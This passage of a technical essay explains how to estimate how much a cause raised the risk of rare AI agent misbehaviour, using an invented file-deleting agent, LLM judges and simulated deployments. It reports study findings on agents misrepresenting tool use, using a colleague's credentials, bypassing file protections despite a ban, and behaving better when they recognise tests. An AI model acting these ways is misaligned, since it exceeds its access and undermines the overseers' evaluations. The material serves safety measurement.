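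For the file-deleting agent, whose true ratio is 50, the estimates would range from about 0.5 to 5,200. About one time in 20, the engineers would conclude that the late training stage had made deletions less likely. They would also get a ratio of 50 or more about one time in 20 if the late stage had no effect. Even this calculation is optimistic, because Wu and Hilton's figure comes after a correction that uses the true probabilities of similar events.

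| Typical error of each estimate (factor) | 95% range of the ratio (factor) | Estimates when the true ratio is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 38 to 65 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 16 to 150 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7 to 340 |
| 5.3 | 104 | 0.5 to 5,200 |
| 10 | 590 | 0.08 to 30,000 |

An estimated ratio must exceed the factor in the second column for its range to exclude 1, the value that means no effect. A court may require proof of a larger effect. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites litigation over silicone breast implants, in which a federal court in California required a "doubling of the risk" to prove that the implants had caused a particular plaintiff's cancer. An estimated ratio of 2.6 would be enough to show a doubling if the errors were a factor of 1.1, but the ratio would have to be about 210 if they were a factor of five.

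Yang and colleagues instead report that, for their rarest single-token events in GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, of the true probability. If p1 is 16 times too high and p0 is 16 times too low, the ratio is about 250 times too high. With errors that large, the estimated ratio must exceed about 250 for the true ratio to be above 1, and about 500 for it to be above 2. Larger errors are possible, since the other 5% of estimates were further off.

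Crude estimates are therefore good enough when the ratio is very large. If the engineers estimate a ratio of 5,000 and it is 100 times too high, the true ratio is 50 and the fraction of attributable risk is still 0.98. If they estimate a ratio of 5 with the same error, the true ratio is 0.05, which means the late stage made deletions less likely.

These calculations assume that the errors in the two estimates are independent, which may overstate the uncertainty when comparing two versions of one agent. If the method makes similar mistakes on both, part of the error cancels in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the range in the example shrinks from 0.5–5,200 to about 12–220. But the benchmarks score each estimate separately, so they do not show how correlated the errors are for two related models.

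Even if both estimates are right on average, their ratio may not be. Suppose the true ratio is 50, and the estimate of p0 is equally likely to be half the true value or one and a half times the true value. The estimated ratio is then either 100 or 33, with an average of 67. Errors in the denominator tend to raise the average ratio, and they raise it more when the estimates are more scattered.

If the engineers can afford to count, they should spend most of their runs on the counterfactual agent. For rare events, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

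1 / (deletions by the factual agent) + 1 / (deletions by the counterfactual agent)

Splitting two million runs evenly would give about 200 deletions in the factual runs and 4 in the counterfactual runs, and the second term would make up 98% of the variance. The best ratio of counterfactual to factual runs is the square root of the risk ratio, which is about seven here. This split would give about 50 factual deletions and 7 counterfactual ones, and the standard deviation would be a fifth lower than with an even split.

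Giving both agents the same queries and random numbers would help much less. The counterfactual agent would still delete a file only about four times in a million runs. Even if the factual agent also deleted the file in all four of those runs, the variance would fall by only about 4%.

### Errors that push the ratio in one direction

The table shows how some errors would change the engineers' result. The judge in the last row wrongly reports a deletion in one run in 100,000, whichever agent it judges.

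| Error | Estimated ratio | Estimated fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.98 |
| p0 estimated as zero | Infinite | 1 |
| p0 ten times too low | 500 | 0.998 |
| p0 ten times too high | 5 | 0.80 |
| Both ten times too high | 50 | 0.98 |
| p1 ten times too high, p0 ten times too low | 5,000 | 0.9998 |
| False alarms by the judge | 15 | 0.93 |

Estimating the baseline as zero is the most misleading error, because the resulting fraction of 1 looks like proof that the agent could not have deleted the file without the late stage. Overestimating the baseline is safer for someone trying to show that the late stage was responsible, because it understates the effect. If the ratio is still large, it is convincing.

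If both estimates are too high or too low by the same factor, the error cancels, so a judge that misses a third of each agent's deletions leaves the ratio unchanged. False alarms distort the ratio because they add the same amount to both probabilities, which raises the smaller one by a larger factor. In the example, false alarms make up 5% of the factual agent's apparent deletions and 71% of the counterfactual agent's.

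Using the same method for both models does not guarantee that its bias will cancel either. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD, which recombines activations, overestimates the rarest events the most. If the late stage made deletions more likely, p0 is the smaller probability and QLD will probably inflate it more. If QLD's estimates were 5 times too high for p1 and 20 times too high for p0, the engineers would get a ratio of 12.5 instead of 50. Importance sampling over inputs has the opposite problem. It often returns zero for the rarest events, and if it returns zero for p0, the ratio is infinite.

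Using a different method for each model can be worse. Suppose the engineers use QLD for the factual agent and importance sampling for the counterfactual one. If the first estimate is ten times too high and the second is ten times too low, they will get a ratio of 100 even if the late stage had no effect. If they swapped the methods, the same errors could hide a real hundredfold effect.

The one good reason to use different methods for p1 and p0 is that counting is unbiased and practical for p1, but p0 may be too small to count. Any error in the method used for p0 then carries over in full to the ratio. The engineers can check that method by also using it on the factual agent and comparing the result with the count. If its estimate is only a fifth of the counted probability, it is probably missing some kinds of deletion. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the method works for p0, since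 the counterfactual agent may delete files in other ways.

Repeating an estimate reveals only some of these errors. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (Paciorek, Stone and Wehner, 2017) distinguishes sampling error, which shrinks as researchers run more simulations, from the error of using an imperfect climate model, which does not. The wrong activation distribution in GA-AMLS is like the imperfect climate model, so the ratio can be wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow.

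### A lower bound when the baseline count is zero

If the counterfactual agent never deletes a file in testing, the estimated ratio is infinite, but the counts can still rule out small ratios. Suppose the engineers observe 10 deletions in 50,000 runs of the factual agent and none in 35,000 runs of the counterfactual agent. If the true ratio were 2, each deletion would have had a 74% chance of coming from the factual agent:

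2 × 50,000 / (2 × 50,000 + 35,000) = 0.74

All ten would have come from it only 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A smaller ratio would make the result even less likely. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the ratio is at least 2.

Showing in this way that the late stage at least doubled the risk takes 85,000 runs. Finding out that it multiplied the risk by 50 takes far more, because measuring p0 to within 10% takes 25 million. The smaller test is also likely to succeed, since at the true p0 of 4 in a million, the counterfactual agent has an 87% chance of completing 35,000 runs without a deletion.

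Jeon, Paciorek and Wehner (2016) argue in *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* that a lower bound is more relevant to attribution than a single best estimate, because it reflects both the size of the effect and the uncertainty about it. Paciorek and colleagues compared ways of calculating such bounds and applied them to the Texas summer of 2011, the state's hottest on record. They used 400 climate simulations with human influence and 400 without, and defined the event by how far the March to August temperature exceeded its 1961–2010 average. The table shows four of their six thresholds, with 95% lower bounds from two methods.

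| Threshold | Simulations above it, with and without human influence | Estimated ratio | Lower bound (Koopman) | Lower bound (likelihood ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.62°C (the actual summer) | 2 and 0 | Infinite | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| 2.0°C | 43 and 0 | Infinite | 16 | 31 |
| 1.5°C | 129 and 3 | 43 | 17 | 19 |
| 0.43°C | 357 and 90 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Both methods find the smallest ratio that is reasonably compatible with the counts, but they measure compatibility differently. The estimated ratio is infinite in both of the first two rows, but only 43 events against none are clearly incompatible with no effect, since two against none are compatible with it, or nearly so.

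Two deletions against none is also the most likely result if the engineers run each agent 10,000 times. When an event is rare, the two models have equal numbers of runs, and there are no counterfactual events, Koopman's lower bound is approximately the number of factual events divided by 2.7. The engineers would therefore need at least three deletions against none to get a bound above 1, and at least six to get a bound above 2.

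Paciorek and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 artificial datasets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, ratio and event probability. The likelihood ratio bound was too high more often than the intended 5% of the time, while Koopman's tended to be cautious. For simple counts, they recommend Koopman's method or one by Wang and Shan that takes more computation.

They advise against the bootstrap, which many climate studies had used. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs with replacement. If none of the counterfactual runs contains the event, none of the new samples will either, so the bootstrap estimates p0 as zero every time and can't show how large p0 might be.

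Fitting a curve to the tail can give a stronger bound from the same simulations. For the actual Texas summer, it raised the lower bound from 1.04 to 12.8, because the fit also used the temperatures of less extreme summers. But the method failed for rainfall. No simulation of either kind was as dry as the real summer, and the lower bound was less than 0.01.

All these bounds need ordinary runs of the counterfactual agent, because a count of zero from importance sampling does not by itself limit p0.

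### Estimating the ratio from the factual agent's deletions

The engineers may be able to estimate the ratio without estimating p1 and p0 separately, by having the counterfactual agent compute how likely it was to write each of the factual agent's deletions.

As before, D(x) is the probability of query x, and f1(o | x) and f0(o | x) are the probabilities of output o under the two agents. Summing over all queries and all outputs that contain a deletion,

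p0 = sum of D(x) · f0(o | x) = sum of D(x) · f1(o | x) · [f0(o | x) / f1(o | x)]

When both sides are divided by p1, the quantity D(x) · f1(o | x) / p1 appears in each term. This is the probability that a deletion by the factual agent, chosen at random, consists of query x and output o. The sum is therefore an average over that agent's deletions:

1 / risk ratio = p0 / p1 = average of f0(o | x) / f1(o | x) over the factual agent's deletions

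Suppose the engineers have three deletions, which take about 15,000 runs to collect, and the ratios f0/f1 are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The average is 0.02, so the risk ratio is 50 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.98. The engineers have to average the ratios before inverting them. Inverting first would give 100, 50 and 33, which average 61.

This is importance sampling with the factual agent as the proposal, so nobody has to build an altered model. The counterfactual agent only has to score three records, whereas estimating p0 to within a factor of ten by counting takes about 750,000 runs. The probabilities of the queries cancel, which removes one of the main obstacles to using importance sampling on real requests. The deletions could come from the company's logs, provided they are a fair sample. If users report only the most damaging deletions, the average describes only those.

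The formula is correct only if the factual agent can produce every deletion that the counterfactual agent can. Otherwise it leaves out the deletions that only the counterfactual agent makes, and the risk ratio is too high. If nine-tenths of the counterfactual agent's deletions come from clean-up scripts that the factual agent never writes, the average is 0.002 instead of 0.02, and the ratio is 500 instead of 50. An altered model that misses such scripts leads to the same error.

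The same practical problem arises if the factual agent does write such scripts, but extremely rarely. If it deletes a file this way once in 100 million runs, the formula is correct on average, but only one in 20,000 of its deletions is of this kind. For those deletions, f0/f1 is about 360, and they account for nine-tenths of the true average. Anyone who samples fewer than several thousand deletions will probably see none of this kind and get a ratio near 500.

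Long outputs cause a second problem, as they do with an altered model. If the two agents differ by 0.01 nats per token, as in the earlier example, f0/f1 for a typical deletion of 1,000 tokens is about 22,000 times lower than the average. An estimate from one typical deletion would give a risk ratio of about a million. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a reliable average would take roughly 22,000 deletions, which would require about 110 million runs of the factual agent. The method is therefore most promising when the suspected cause changes only a few decisions and leaves the rest of the agent's writing almost unchanged.

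Both problems usually make the ratio too high. The engineers can guard against this by also running the counterfactual agent, because those runs include every kind of deletion at its natural rate. They might then report an estimate of 50 from the factual agent's deletions and a lower bound of 2 from the counts.

This formula is a derivation, not an established method. A short literature search found no test of it on language models, and no risk ratio for AI misbehavior calculated with any rare-event method. Researchers could test it on an event that happens often enough to count directly in both models' outputs, such as complying with a harmful request, using versions of a model from before and after a stage of safety training.

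The closest work on rare events is by Eshra and colleagues, who compared 12 models on the same distributions of random prompts. Because the models differ in many ways, dividing one model's probability by another's would not isolate the effect of a single cause. Each estimate by Angell and colleagues could be the numerator or denominator of a risk ratio.

Research on attributing agents' failures has mostly dealt with common ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should blame a failure on something in an agent's history without rerunning the agent with that thing changed. They review several methods that do this, including Causal Agent Replay, which keeps the recorded actions up to a chosen step, changes something there, and runs the agent forward repeatedly to compare the outcomes. Another study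 ran three to five continuations for each version of the history, which is far too few to measure a probability of 2 in 10,000.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show why a source's share of failures should be compared with its share of all tasks. In a safety test for agents, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of all tasks, so the first figure is not evidence that these responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, Pakhomov and Nijkamp got an odds ratio (which compares odds instead of probabilities) of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial reduction in the odds, no effect or a doubling.

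### One query or a million

The ratio of 50 applies to a single query. The ratio between the probabilities of at least one deletion in a whole deployment shrinks toward 1 as the number of queries grows.

| Queries | At least one deletion, factual agent | At least one deletion, counterfactual agent | Ratio | Expected deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0004% | 50 | 0.0002 and 0.000004 |
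| 10,000 | 86% | 3.9% | 22 | 2 and 0.04 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 33% | 3.0 | 20 and 0.4 |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 200 and 4 |

The ratio shrinks because no probability can exceed 1. With a baseline of 98%, it cannot be higher than 1/0.98, or about 1.02, whatever the late stage did. The Texas results follow the same pattern. At the lowest threshold, 90 of the 400 simulations without human influence counted as events, so the estimated ratio could not have been higher than about 4.4.

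The expected numbers of deletions have no such ceiling, and their ratio stays at 50. In a million queries, the factual agent deletes about 200 protected files and the counterfactual agent about 4, so about 196 of the deletions are due to the late stage.

Which figure is relevant depends on the question. For a user who lost a file, the relevant ratio is 50, because it describes a single run. The expected numbers are more useful to a regulator who wants to know how much harm the late stage did in total. The ratio of 1.02 is relevant only to whether the company would have had at least one deletion without the late stage, and it almost certainly would have. A company could quote this ratio accurately and still give the false impression that the late stage hardly mattered.

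The ratio for the whole deployment of a million queries can also look deceptively precise. If the engineers' estimates of p1 and p0 could each be off by a factor of five in either direction, that ratio would still be between 1.0 and 1.8, but the ratio per query could be anywhere from 2 to 1,250.

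## Whether the estimates apply to a real incident

The engineers calculate their ratio from test runs. A judge decides which runs contain a deletion, the queries come from a log or a generator, and simulated tools may replace the user's computer. If these conditions differ from those of the incident, even a precise ratio can be wrong for that incident.

### False alarms set a floor

Let r be the share of real deletions that the judge reports, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly reports as deletions. Then

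measured probability = r · p + f · (1 − p)

When p is tiny, the second term is almost exactly f, so the measured probability can't fall much below f, however rarely the agent deletes a file. Suppose the judge catches every deletion but also flags one harmless run in 10,000. A million runs of each agent would give:

| | Factual agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real deletions | 200 | 4 |
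| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged runs | 300 | 104 |

The measured ratio is about 2.9 instead of 50, and the fraction of attributable risk falls from 0.98 to 0.65. Even if the counterfactual agent never deleted anything, the measured ratio would be only 3.

Missed deletions distort the measured rate less than false alarms do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the measured share, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by a tenth.

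Solving the equation for p gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (measured probability − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate r and f from outputs that people have labeled. The correction is useful for common events, but for the counterfactual agent it requires subtracting about 100 false alarms from 104 flagged runs. If the estimate of f were 5% too high, the corrected p0 would be negative. Even an estimate of f accurate to within 2% would leave p0 uncertain by half, and getting that accuracy would take about 2,500 false alarms, which would require about 25 million harmless runs.

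It takes far less work for people to read the flagged runs. In the example, they would read 404 records and discard 200, which restores the counts of 200 and 4. For the factual agent, they could instead read a random sample and multiply the count by the share they confirm. Sampling would not work for the counterfactual agent, because 50 of its flagged runs would contain only about two real deletions.

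Importance sampling makes this check more urgent, because a false alarm can have a much larger weight than a real deletion. When the altered agent deletes the file in 20% of its runs, each deletion has a weight of 0.001 and each harmless run has a weight of about 1.25. A single false alarm in 1,000 runs counts as much as 1,250 deletions and raises the estimate from 2 in 10,000 to 14.5 in 10,000. People have only about 200 flagged runs to read, and they can start with the largest weights. Dobi and colleagues have a similar rule for unexpected jumps in a measured rate. Experts review the flagged items that most influence the rate before anyone accepts the change as real.

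People who read only the flagged runs will not find the deletions the judge missed. If the judge caught all of the factual agent's deletions but only half of the counterfactual agent's, the engineers would get a ratio of 100. Searching the unflagged runs by hand is impractical when only two in a million contain a missed deletion. The engineers could lower the judge's threshold to flag more runs for people to read. A better option is to have a program compare the protected folder before and after each run. The judge would then see only the runs in which a file had disappeared, and would only have to decide whether the user had asked to keep it.

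### How reliable judges are

Recent audits give good reason to check flagged outputs. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters judged only 1,437 (22%) of 6,642 outputs flagged by the StrongREJECT judge to be harmful. The outputs came from attacks on four open models. Some of the attacks used a judge's feedback to choose or improve their prompts and outputs, so the share of false alarms may be lower for ordinary requests. But Angell and colleagues used the same judge, with a stricter threshold, for their harmful requests, and false alarms could distort their lowest probabilities most.

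A second judge may not help much. The same audit gave four other judges a balanced set of harmful and harmless outputs, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. This was a hard test, since another judge had already labeled every output in the set harmful. But for some kinds of request the judges almost unanimously gave the wrong label, so a panel of judges is a poor substitute for a human reader.

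Attribution also requires the judge to be equally good at grading both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration for both models can reverse a comparison between them, and in Fiedler's case study the reversed result appeared reliable.

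Two versions of one agent should differ less than Qwen and Gemma do, but even small errors matter when events are rare. Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 for the factual agent and 1.5 in 10,000 for the counterfactual one. If the engineers subtract 1 in 10,000 from both measured probabilities, they get a ratio of 3.7.

An incident also needs its own definition of the event. Deleting a file is usually harmless, and it counts here only because the user had asked to keep it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that their verdicts rarely changed when the context or the definition of safety departed from what they already treated as unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence,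 than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Before relying on a judge, the engineers could test it on pairs of records that differ only in whether the user asked to keep the file.

### Which queries the ratio describes

A ratio of 50 is an average over all queries, and it may be far from the ratio for the kind of request that led to the incident. Suppose 1% of users' requests ask the agent to clean up a folder:

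| Request | Share of queries | Factual agent | Counterfactual agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | 1% | 1.9% | 0.01% | 190 |
| Any other | 99% | 0.001% | 0.0003% | 3.3 |
| All | 100% | 0.02% | 0.0004% | 50 |

The relevant fraction of attributable risk is 0.995 if the incident began with a clean-up request and 0.7 otherwise. The engineers should therefore sample queries similar to the one in the incident, but from a reasonably broad group, since small changes in wording can change the risk of a single query by orders of magnitude. They should also choose the group before they see any results, so that they can't choose it to get the ratio they want.

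The natural source is the company's own traffic, and OpenAI has published the most relevant measurements. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with a released model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader model labeled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers later compared the rates with those in real use. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had started using the method before releases.

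The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, close to the invented agent's p1. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

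Estimated ratios between models can be less accurate than the estimated rates for each model. In one comparison of successive releases, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies in real use, but only from 0.7 to 1.3 in the simulations. The simulations correctly showed an increase, but it was about twofold rather than twentyfold. Part of the real increase may have come from changes in users or system prompts, so risk ratios should be estimated by replaying the same conversations with both models.

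These rates describe only some of OpenAI's traffic. The main study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it would have excluded most of what a file-deleting agent does. Rates also often varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, so the engineers should use queries from around the time of the incident.

Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier usage or a small beta test, but past queries are a weaker guide when people change how they use a system. Attackers who adapt can also bias a risk ratio. If they refined their prompts against the factual agent, those prompts will probably work less well on the counterfactual one, making the ratio too high. If the company had released the counterfactual agent instead, the attackers would have refined their prompts against that. The engineers can reduce this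 bias by giving testers the same time and budget to attack each agent.

### What a developer, an outside evaluator and a court could run

The methods an investigator can use depend on how much access they have to both models. Each level of access in the table also allows the methods in the rows above it.

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading replies | Counting, lower bounds from counts, stepwise search over prompts |
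| Having the model continue a given text | Random walks over outputs, copying promising partial outputs |
| Token probabilities for a given text | Estimating the ratio from the factual agent's deletions |
| Weights and activations | Steered or trained proposals, gradient search over inputs, extrapolation from activations |

A developer can use all of them, provided it kept the right copies of the model. If the suspected cause is a line in the system prompt, the developer only has to remove the line. If it is the last stage of training, the developer needs the version saved just before that stage. A cause in the middle of training is much harder to remove, because the developer would have to repeat every later stage. Retraining would also introduce chance differences, so one retrained model might not be enough.

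Outside evaluators can often only send queries, and companies rarely offer the counterfactual model to the public. An earlier release may be the nearest substitute, but it usually differs in many ways besides the suspected cause. The factual model may also become unavailable, because companies often update or withdraw closed models without notice, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The paper also reports that sending harmful queries often got the researchers' accounts suspended. Angell and colleagues suggest that later work could build proposals using only text continuations and next-token probabilities, which would let more outsiders use importance sampling.

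Outsiders also lack the company's query logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection with five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the resulting rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. Two independent errors of that size would make the ratio of two models' rates uncertain by a factor of about 30, although using the same conversations for both models should cancel part of the error.

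Estimates based on WildChat are much less accurate for agents. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as companies usually hide it from outsiders, had a smaller effect, raising the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

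A court might be able to order more access than an evaluator could get by asking. It could require the company to preserve both models, the query logs and the record of the incident, and to let an independent expert run tests on the company's computers. Preservation is urgent because a deleted model can't be recovered. The expert might not need the advanced methods. To show that the late stage at least doubled the risk, the expert might need as few as 85,000 runs, and would only have to run both agents and read the flagged records. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the counterfactual runs would contain three or four false alarms, enough to ruin the result if nobody read them.

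### Runs with many turns and tools

An agent's run alternates between the model's actions and its environment's responses, such as a file listing, an error message or a reply from the user. The probabilities of these responses cancel out of the importance weights, so calculating the weights requires only the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to conversations by having a simulated user write each new message in response to the conversation so far. The weight would be the product of the ratios for all the model's replies. They did not test this extension because of the computing power it would take. The weights would also become less stable as the conversation got longer.

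The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel only if the environment responds to both models in the same way. If one agent has permissions that the other lacks, or a website changes between the two sets of runs, the weights will be wrong. The engineers can avoid much of this by starting every run from a copy of the same computer.

A test also needs tool responses, and nobody would run a test agent on users' real files to get them. Williams and colleagues studied a simulation in which another model imitated the tools, using about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only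 network services.

A simulation that looks realistic can still give wrong estimates if a deletion depends on a rare response. Suppose both agents delete protected files only after an error message that appears in one run in 1,000. If the simulation never produces that message, both estimates will be zero. If it produces the message ten times too often, both estimates will be ten times too high, but their ratio will still be correct. The ratio will be wrong if only one agent's deletions depend on the message.

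The engineers could instead start from the record of the incident, cut it shortly before the deletion, and let each agent continue many times. A deletion is then much more common and therefore easier to count, but the result covers only part of the effect. Suppose every deletion passes through a moment when the agent starts a clean-up script:

| | Factual agent | Counterfactual agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
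| Starts a script | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 5 |
| Deletes the file after starting one | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 10 |
| Both | 2 in 10,000 | 4 in a million | 50 |

Continuing from the script would give a ratio of 10, which would leave out the late stage's effect on how often the agent starts a script.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three recent models on continuations of 100 public coding sessions. They cut each session partway through, and an auditor model then wrote the user's messages and the tool results. In one scenario, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's working credentials lay in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. Because the auditor set up this situation, these rates do not show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. To estimate that,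 an investigator would also have to know how often the situation arises.

The same setup can test an instruction as a possible cause. When Lim and Neo changed the project's instructions to explicitly ban bypassing file protections, two of the models stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

### Agents that recognize a test

If an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, even an exact estimate applies to the test rather than to the real incident. Importance weights do not fix this, because they only correct for the difference between the altered and original agents, and both agents are run in the test.

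Conventional tests are easy for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test, and for 5.4% of real conversations. It showed suspicion less often during the task itself, when nobody had asked. Its reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% in real use. When the researchers replayed real conversations, all their measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

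Coding agents also seem to rarely suspect a test when it starts from a real session. In Lim and Neo's 900 continuations, no model said it was in a test, and models raised the possibility in five, compared with one in 100 of the original sessions. But these counts include only suspicions that a model put into words.

Even a low overall rate of suspicion can also distort the estimate for a rare event, if the suspicion arises in the runs where the agent would otherwise misbehave. Three of the five suspicions arose in a scenario where a file was locked, the kind of moment when an agent might break a rule. The factual agent deletes a protected file in 2 runs out of 10,000. If it recognized the test in exactly those runs and held back, it would be aware of the test in only 0.02% of runs, but the measured p1 would be zero.

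Unequal awareness distorts the ratio. Let a1 be the share of would-be deletions that the factual agent avoids because it recognizes the test, and a0 the same share for the counterfactual agent. Then

measured ratio = true ratio · (1 − a1) / (1 − a0)

| a1 | a0 | Measured ratio (true ratio 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 5.6 |
| 98% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 450 |

If the late stage made the agent both more likely to delete files and better at recognizing tests, the ratio will be too low, as in the third row, where the late stage appears to have had no effect. The engineers should therefore measure how well both agents recognize tests, especially in situations where a deletion is likely.

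They can also compare the test with real use. If the factual agent made 200 forbidden deletions per million runs in the company's logs but only 20 in the test, something in the test is wrong. The cause could be the judge, the queries, the simulated tools or the agent's awareness that it is being tested. They can check the counterfactual agent this way only if the company once released it, for example as the previous version of the product.
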